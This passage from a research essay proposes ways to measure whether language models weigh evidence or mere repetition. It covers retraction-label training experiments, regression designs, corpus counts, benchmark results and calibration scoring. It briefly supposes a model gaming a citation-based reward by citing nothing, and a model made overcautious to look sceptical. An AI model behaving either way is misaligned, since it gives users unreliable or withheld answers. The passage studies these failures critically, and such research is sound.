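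Software can check every paper that an answer cites for retraction, even if the model never requests the check. Publishers already offer human readers something similar. Tay describes a small "Check for Updates" badge on PDFs that shows whether a paper has been retracted, and notes that most readers never click it. An automatic check would catch the retractions that those readers miss, but it has nothing to look up when the model states a finding from memory without a citation. It would also miss a review article that is still in good standing but relies on a retracted trial.

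Finding the current evidence doesn't guarantee that the model will use it properly, either, as Zeng and colleagues found with revised guidelines.

Developers could reward models for checking a claim's standing. *Dead Science Walking* proposes a score for AI research systems: one minus the share of an answer's supporting citations that are retracted papers cited without a warning. The score is meant for benchmarks, but developers could also use it as a training reward. However, an answer with no citations gets a perfect score, so a model trained on this reward alone might learn to stop citing anything.

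### An experiment with retraction labels

No published pretraining run appears to have used retraction status as a signal. Paul and colleagues used it to choose what a model should unlearn, and Chen and colleagues used it to train a model to detect retracted papers. Neither tested whether marking a paper as retracted in the training data makes a model less likely to treat the paper's finding as true. The experiment could be small because it can continue training an open pretrained model, using invented findings that were not in the model's earlier training data.

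**Data.** The dataset contains 3,000 findings, each about an invented drug. Each finding has two papers that disagree, for instance on whether the drug lowers blood pressure, and a journal has retracted one of them. The findings form two groups of 1,500.

- The *teaching* findings each have eight later reports of independent trials. If the retraction was for unreliable data, the later trials all contradict the retracted paper. If it was over a copyright dispute, they support the retracted paper in half the cases. This lets the model learn what each kind of retraction implies.
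- The *test* findings have no later trials. Instead, one, four or 16 articles repeat the retracted paper's claim and cite it as their only source. The retracted claim therefore appears in 67%, 83% or 94% of the documents about that drug.

The teaching findings have no such articles, because otherwise the model could learn that retracted papers usually agree with most of the text. The total is about 28,500 documents, fewer than Slocum and colleagues used to implant a single claim.

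A label at the start of each paper gives its status: no notice, retracted for unreliable data, or retracted over a copyright dispute. As in Gao and colleagues' work, the label is part of the model's input, but the model isn't penalized for failing to predict it. The papers are mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text, and the last tenth of training uses only ordinary text without labels.

**Comparison runs.** The training text is otherwise the same in all six runs.

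| Run | Change to the text | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | None | How far the model follows frequency |
| Correct labels | Status line on each paper | The main question |
| Shuffled labels | The same lines, assigned at random | Whether any gain comes from the format |
| Separate notices | Retractions appear only in separate documents | Roughly what models read today |
| Deletion | No retracted papers, but the articles citing them remain | Whether filtering does as well |
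| Traced labels | Articles that rely on a retracted paper have a label too | Whether the model needs help to connect copies with their source |

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on ten passes through about 28 million tokens would take a few hours on one modern graphics processor. Researchers could therefore repeat each run three times and also train a model with 7 billion parameters. The larger model is worth including because Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the effect of tags grew with model size.

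**What would count as success.** The test is a plain question about the drug, with no label or document in the prompt. The score is the probability of the supported answer divided by the combined probability of both answers. A model that followed frequency would score about 17% when four articles repeat the retracted claim. The correct labels would succeed if they

- raised this score above 50% for papers retracted for unreliable data, and at least 20 points above the score with shuffled labels,
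- changed it by less than five points for papers retracted over copyright, and
- lowered scores on general tests by no more than one point.

The condition on copyright matters because without it a model could succeed by disbelieving anything marked "retracted". The researchers should also ask the model whether it knows of the retraction, and ask it questions that depend on the finding without stating it, such as which of two drugs suits a patient with high blood pressure.

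Correct labels may well fail even if traced labels work, because the model would have to connect 16 unlabelled articles with the one paper they cite, and it may not remember which source a claim came from. If so, developers would have to trace citations before training, as Puy and colleagues did for the irrigation figures. If the labels worked only when the prompt also contained one, they would help a search system but not a model answering from memory.

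Success with invented drugs would justify a second test on real papers. Gracia's matches in peS2o include roughly 3,300 papers whose retraction notices mention errors or unreliable results, and labelling them would require little more than the Retraction Watch database. It would be harder to find claims in those papers that independent studies have since settled.

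## How could we measure whether a model tracks evidence or frequency?

Well-supported claims are usually also repeated often, so a test of ordinary facts can't show whether a model tracks evidence or frequency. The test also needs claims for which the two differ, such as a common claim with little evidence behind it.

Measuring accuracy alone also misses some of the effects of frequency. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) grouped questions by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page, a common stand-in for how often training text mentions the subject. Correct answers rose from 5% for the least popular subjects to 52% for the most popular, but wrong answers that drew on something the model associated with the subject also rose, from 1% to 14%. More exposure seems to strengthen wrong associations as well as right ones.

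### A two-by-two design

Researchers could sort claims into four groups by how often they are repeated and how well the evidence supports them. The claim that smoking causes lung cancer is common and well supported, while the claim that people use only 10% of their brains is common and poorly supported. The result of a large trial that few people noticed is rare and well supported. A finding that rests only on an obscure retracted paper is rare and poorly supported.

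The researchers would then ask a model whether each claim is true and record how often it endorses the claims in each group. The rates below are invented.

| | Well supported | Poorly supported |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 95% | 80% |
| Rare | 55% | 20% |

Suppose a model endorses frequent claims 40 points more than rare ones when both are well supported, and 60 points more when both are poorly supported. Frequency then raises endorsement by 50 points on average. Better support raises it by 15 points for frequent claims and 35 for rare ones, an average of 25. The model responds to evidence, but twice as much to frequency. If we tested only frequent, well-supported claims and rare, poorly supported ones, we would find a gap of 75 points but couldn't tell how much of it came from frequency and how much from support.

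A logistic regression expresses the same comparison in odds:

ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] = *b*₀ + *b*₁*F* + *b*₂*S*.

Here *p* is the probability that the model endorses a claim, *F* is 1 for frequent claims and 0 for rare ones, and *S* is 1 for well-supported claims and 0 for the rest. With equal numbers of claims in each group, the invented rates give *b*₀ = −1.38, *b*₁ = 2.76 and *b*₂ = 1.58. The constant *b*₀ corresponds to the 20% endorsement rate for rare, poorly supported claims. The other two coefficients mean that frequency multiplies the odds of endorsement by about 16 and good support multiplies them by about 5.

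A model that followed only frequency would have a *b*₂ of zero. A model that weighed the evidence perfectly would have a *b*₁ of zero, because a claim's standing already includes any independent support its repetitions provide.

Evidence has almost the same effect on the odds of endorsement for frequent claims (a factor of 4.8) as for rare ones (4.9). In percentage points, its effect looks smaller for frequent claims (15 points against 35) because endorsement of those claims is already close to 100%. Researchers who looked only at percentages might wrongly conclude that repetition makes a model less sensitive to evidence.

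If researchers know how many documents assert each claim, they can replace *F* with the logarithm of that number. For example, if the frequent claims each appear in 10,000 documents and the rare ones in 100, each tenfold increase in documents adds 1.38 to the log odds. Better support raises the log odds as much as appearing in about 14 times as many documents. Researchers could compare this multiple across models.

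The regression should also include other differences between the claims. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) warns that in ordinary tests, an answer's popularity is hard to separate from its plausibility and the difficulty of the question.

### Counting assertions instead of phrases

When a model's training text is public, software can count how often a phrase appears in it. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) indexed four public collections totaling about 5 trillion tokens. Their index lists every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow it, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. To count them, the software only has to find the first and the last. Counting a phrase in a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

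But a search for "vaccines cause autism" misses paraphrases such as "the MMR jab made him autistic". It also includes denials of the claim, as counts of paired names do.

It is hard to count even how often a text mentions a particular person, place or thing. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) used software to link each mention in English Wikipedia to its subject, so that "the team" could count as a mention of the Buffalo Bills. The share of retrieved passages that were about the right subject stayed above 97% as they retrieved more. When they searched for exact names instead, the share fell to 84%. Adding nicknames and ignoring capital letters lowered it to 27%, since "Buffalo" can also mean a city or an animal. Their method counts mentions without identifying what a passage asserts.

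To count how many documents assert a claim, someone has to judge each document's stance on it. *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset* (2022) uses two labels, one for whether an article contains a claim and one for whether the article supports it. Annotators labelled 573 article-claim pairs by hand and found the claim present in 323.

Researchers could combine a broad search with a smaller sample of this kind. Suppose a search for many phrasings finds 10,000 documents, and readers check 400 of them at random. If 240 assert the claim, 120 deny it and 40 do neither, about 6,000 of the documents assert it, give or take 500. The true number is probably higher, because the search will have missed some phrasings. By the same estimate, about 3,000 documents deny the claim, and these should enter the regression separately.

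Most companies don't publish their training text, so researchers often estimate frequency from Wikipedia page views. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* found an average correlation of 0.70 across 22 models between page views and the probability that a model assigned to a name. Page views may therefore be adequate for comparing famous and obscure people, but they can't measure how many pages make a particular claim about a person.

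### What different study designs can prove

| Design | What researchers control | What it can prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question a released model about existing claims | Which claims to include | Endorsement rises with frequency or standing in a real model | Other differences between the claims may explain the result |
| Compare models trained before and after a retraction or reversal | Which claims and dates to compare | Answers changed after the event by more than the general trend | The event changes the amount of text as well as the claim's standing |
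| Train models on constructed text | Both frequency and standing | Changing either one changes the answers | Invented claims and small models may not be representative |

Studies of released models, such as Liu and colleagues' comparison of 12 languages, are the most realistic. But even a strong correlation doesn't show that frequency caused the result, because a frequent claim may also be older, simpler or more plausible than a rare one.

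A retraction or reversal lets researchers follow the same claim over time. Yearly models like those of He and colleagues are suited to this. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), each one builds on the previous year's model. A simple comparison of two years isn't enough, though, because models change for many reasons. Suppose that endorsement of a set of retracted claims falls from 70% to 55%, while endorsement of similar claims with no retraction falls from 68% to 63%. The estimated effect of the retractions is the difference between the two changes:

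(55 − 70) − (63 − 68) = −10 points.

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) used this method, called difference-in-differences, to estimate how much training on a passage improves a model's predictions of that passage. The method assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the event, and that the event had no effect before it happened. These assumptions are plausible for passages shuffled into a random order, but less so for retractions, because journals don't choose papers to retract at random and doubts often circulate for years beforehand, as they did with Wakefield's paper.

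A well-publicised retraction produces many new pages that deny the claim, so even a model that followed only frequency might change its answer. Little-noticed retractions are more informative, because they weaken the evidence for a claim but hardly change how often it is asserted or denied.

A model's behaviour can also change abruptly between two points in training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* tested the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on simple arithmetic after examples whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3. The model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on standard benchmarks stayed stable. Researchers who compare one version from before an event with one from after it could mistake such a swing for an effect of the event, so they should test several versions from each side.

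Training models on random subsets of a document collection avoids the problem of non-random events. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes this method, which compares models trained on a given document with models that were not. The same could be done with retraction notices, but it would require training many models.

Constructed text gives the most control. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used it to vary frequency, by continuing the training of three models on text about 50 pairs of invented people. Some facts were true of both people in a pair, so they gave no reason to prefer one as the answer to a question. The text mentioned such a fact more often for one person than for the other. The more unequal the mentions, the more the models favoured the person mentioned more often. The effect was about ten times as strong in Ministral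 3 as in Llama 3.2, so a result from one model may not carry over to another.

That experiment did not vary standing. The proposed experiment with retraction labels varies both standing and frequency, but its repeated claims always come from the retracted paper. Adding findings where the later articles repeat the supported paper instead would complete the two-by-two design.

Constructed text should also contain a realistic mix of common and rare names. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and Elazar, 2026) reports on models with 163 million parameters, trained on ordinary text mixed with a task that compares two entities. The models went through a phase of answering by how common the entities were, and they never got past it if they had too few examples of the task. When all the entities were equally common, this phase was weaker and the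 models learned the task faster. Text where every name is equally common could therefore make models look less dependent on frequency than they are. The paper found the same phases in the much larger OLMo 2 32B, which suggests that small experiments can predict some of what happens in large models.

### The closest existing benchmark

No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary a claim's frequency in training text independently of the strength of the evidence for it. The closest is *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026), which does something similar within a prompt. It uses 500 invented scenarios in which sources disagree, and varies three factors independently: how often a source has been right before, how clearly its evidence identifies the thing in question, and whether two reports come from separate evidence.

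In a related set of comparisons, they added support for a claim one step at a time. They repeated a report, then had a second speaker pass on the same evidence, then gave the second speaker separate evidence. In another set, they swapped the track records of two conflicting sources. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four. The table shows how many percentage points each change moved the choices of five of the 13 models.

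| Model | Report repeated | Second speaker, same evidence | Second speaker, separate evidence | Track records swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 | 0.7 |

Ideally, the first two columns would be zero. The last would be 100, because the two sources differ only in their track records. GPT-5.4 comes close to the ideal on repetition but makes little use of track records. GPT-6 Sol uses track records perfectly, but apparently chose a claim less often after seeing its report repeated, which is also a mistake.

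All five models responded more to separate evidence than to repetition, but the size of the response depended on the set-up. In the part of the benchmark that crosses all three factors, separate evidence moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points. The results cover only claims in the prompt, not claims learned in training.

### Ways to get a misleading result

We need to observe a model's choices, not just ask which source it trusts. Qwen3.5-27B identified the source with the better record 99% of the time, but swapping the records hardly changed its answers. Schuster and colleagues found that models usually stated a stronger preference when asked directly than they showed in their choices (139 of 195 comparisons), even when both preferences were in the same direction.

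The prompt can also create the behaviour a test is meant to measure. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt, the effect of swapping track records in Qwen3.5-27B rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points. When they organised those facts into a record and added a rule for weighing evidence, the effect reached 64.4 points. A test of a model's default behaviour should therefore use a plain question that doesn't mention evidence, reliability or retractions.

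The wording of the answers can also reveal which ones are true. Namjoo and colleagues applied their classifier, which uses only surface features, to 13 benchmarks besides TruthfulQA. In HaluEval QA, a test of whether models can spot invented answers, the false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. Given a random true answer and a random false one, the classifier would rank the true one higher 97% of the time. In a two-by-two test, researchers could write the claims in all four groups to the same template, then check that a similar classifier can't distinguish the groups.

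Researchers can also avoid asking a question at all. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) compares how probable a claim is after a prompt that introduces a factual statement and after one that introduces a non-factual statement:

[ln P(claim | factual prompt) − ln P(claim | non-factual prompt)] ÷ *L*.

*L* is the claim's length in tokens, and the final score averages five wordings of the prompts. A familiar phrase is likely to be fairly probable after both prompts, so the subtraction should remove some of its advantage. If a question has several possible wrong answers, we need to add their probabilities, as in Krestnikov's measure.

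Tests of what a model learned in training should be run with search tools off. A chatbot with web access may find a retraction notice that was not in its model's training data, which would raise *b*₂ without any change in the model. Testing the same model with and without search would show how much of *b*₂ comes from training and how much from search.

A model can also score well on discredited claims by rarely endorsing any claim. Suppose a developer makes the imaginary model more cautious, which lowers its log odds of endorsing each claim by 2.

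| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, well supported | 95% | 72% |
| Frequent, poorly supported | 80% | 35% |
| Rare, well supported | 55% | 14% |
| Rare, poorly supported | 20% | 3% |

Only *b*₀ has changed, so the model is no better at distinguishing strong claims from weak ones, and it now rejects most of the rare, well-supported claims. A test made up only of popular myths would still show a large improvement, with endorsement falling from 80% to 35%. Any test of scepticism therefore needs sound claims as well, just as tests of retraction knowledge need valid papers to reveal false alarms.

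Finally, the labels may be wrong or disputed. *TruthEval* (2024) sorts 885 statements into categories such as facts, controversies and misconceptions, and acknowledges that controversies and misconceptions can be hard to tell apart. It says its categories differ mainly in the proportion of people who believe a statement. Labels based on belief can't measure a statement's standing, because standing is supposed to be separate from popularity.

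Even random errors in labeling which claims are well supported can make a model appear to follow frequency. Suppose a model ignores frequency and endorses 90% of well-supported claims and 10% of the others. Suppose also that 80% of frequent claims and 20% of rare ones are well supported, and that a random fifth of the labels are wrong. Among frequent claims labeled "well supported", 94% actually are, and the model endorses 85%. Among rare claims with that label, only half are well supported, and the model endorses 50%. The wrong labels create this 35-point gap, which looks like an effect of frequency. Choosing equal numbers of claims for each group doesn't help, because each group still contains the same share of mislabeled claims. Researchers need more accurate labels, or constructed text in which they control how well each claim is supported.

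### Scoring uncertainty

"Poorly supported" does not mean false, so a model that flatly denies every weak claim is also wrong. A better test asks for the probability that a claim is true and scores the answer once the truth is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better. If a share *q* of similar claims turn out to be true, the expected score is

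(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. A model therefore can't improve its expected score by exaggerating its confidence or its doubt.

To calculate the score, researchers need claims that later evidence has settled, such as findings that were uncertain at a model's knowledge cutoff and that large trials have since tested. For invented claims, they can instead calculate the right probability from the evidence they put in the text.

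Suppose that 95% of the well-supported claims in the two-by-two test are true, along with 30% of the poorly supported ones, and that the imaginary model's original endorsement rates are the probabilities it assigns. Its average probability is 62.5%, which matches the share of all the claims that are true, so it looks well calibrated overall. But its probabilities are 50 points too high for frequent, poorly supported claims and 40 points too low for rare, well-supported ones. Its average Brier score is 0.234, the same as if it had assigned 62.5% to every claim. A model that assigned 95% to well-supported claims and 30% to poorly supported ones would score 0.129. Researchers should therefore report calibration for each of the four groups as well as overall.

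Consistent answers are not a reliable sign of justified confidence. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context to the prompt, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, the model's accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%. Its answers held up better when it also knew related facts, which is one reason to include the tests of belief depth that researchers use on implanted claims.

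The test should also let a model answer that it can't tell, and count those answers separately. Schuster and colleagues offered that option for two conflicting tables with no sources, where it was the only justified answer. Qwen2.5 32B gave it a probability of 59.4%, and OLMo 2 7B gave it 0.2%. Forcing the models to choose a table would have hidden this difference.
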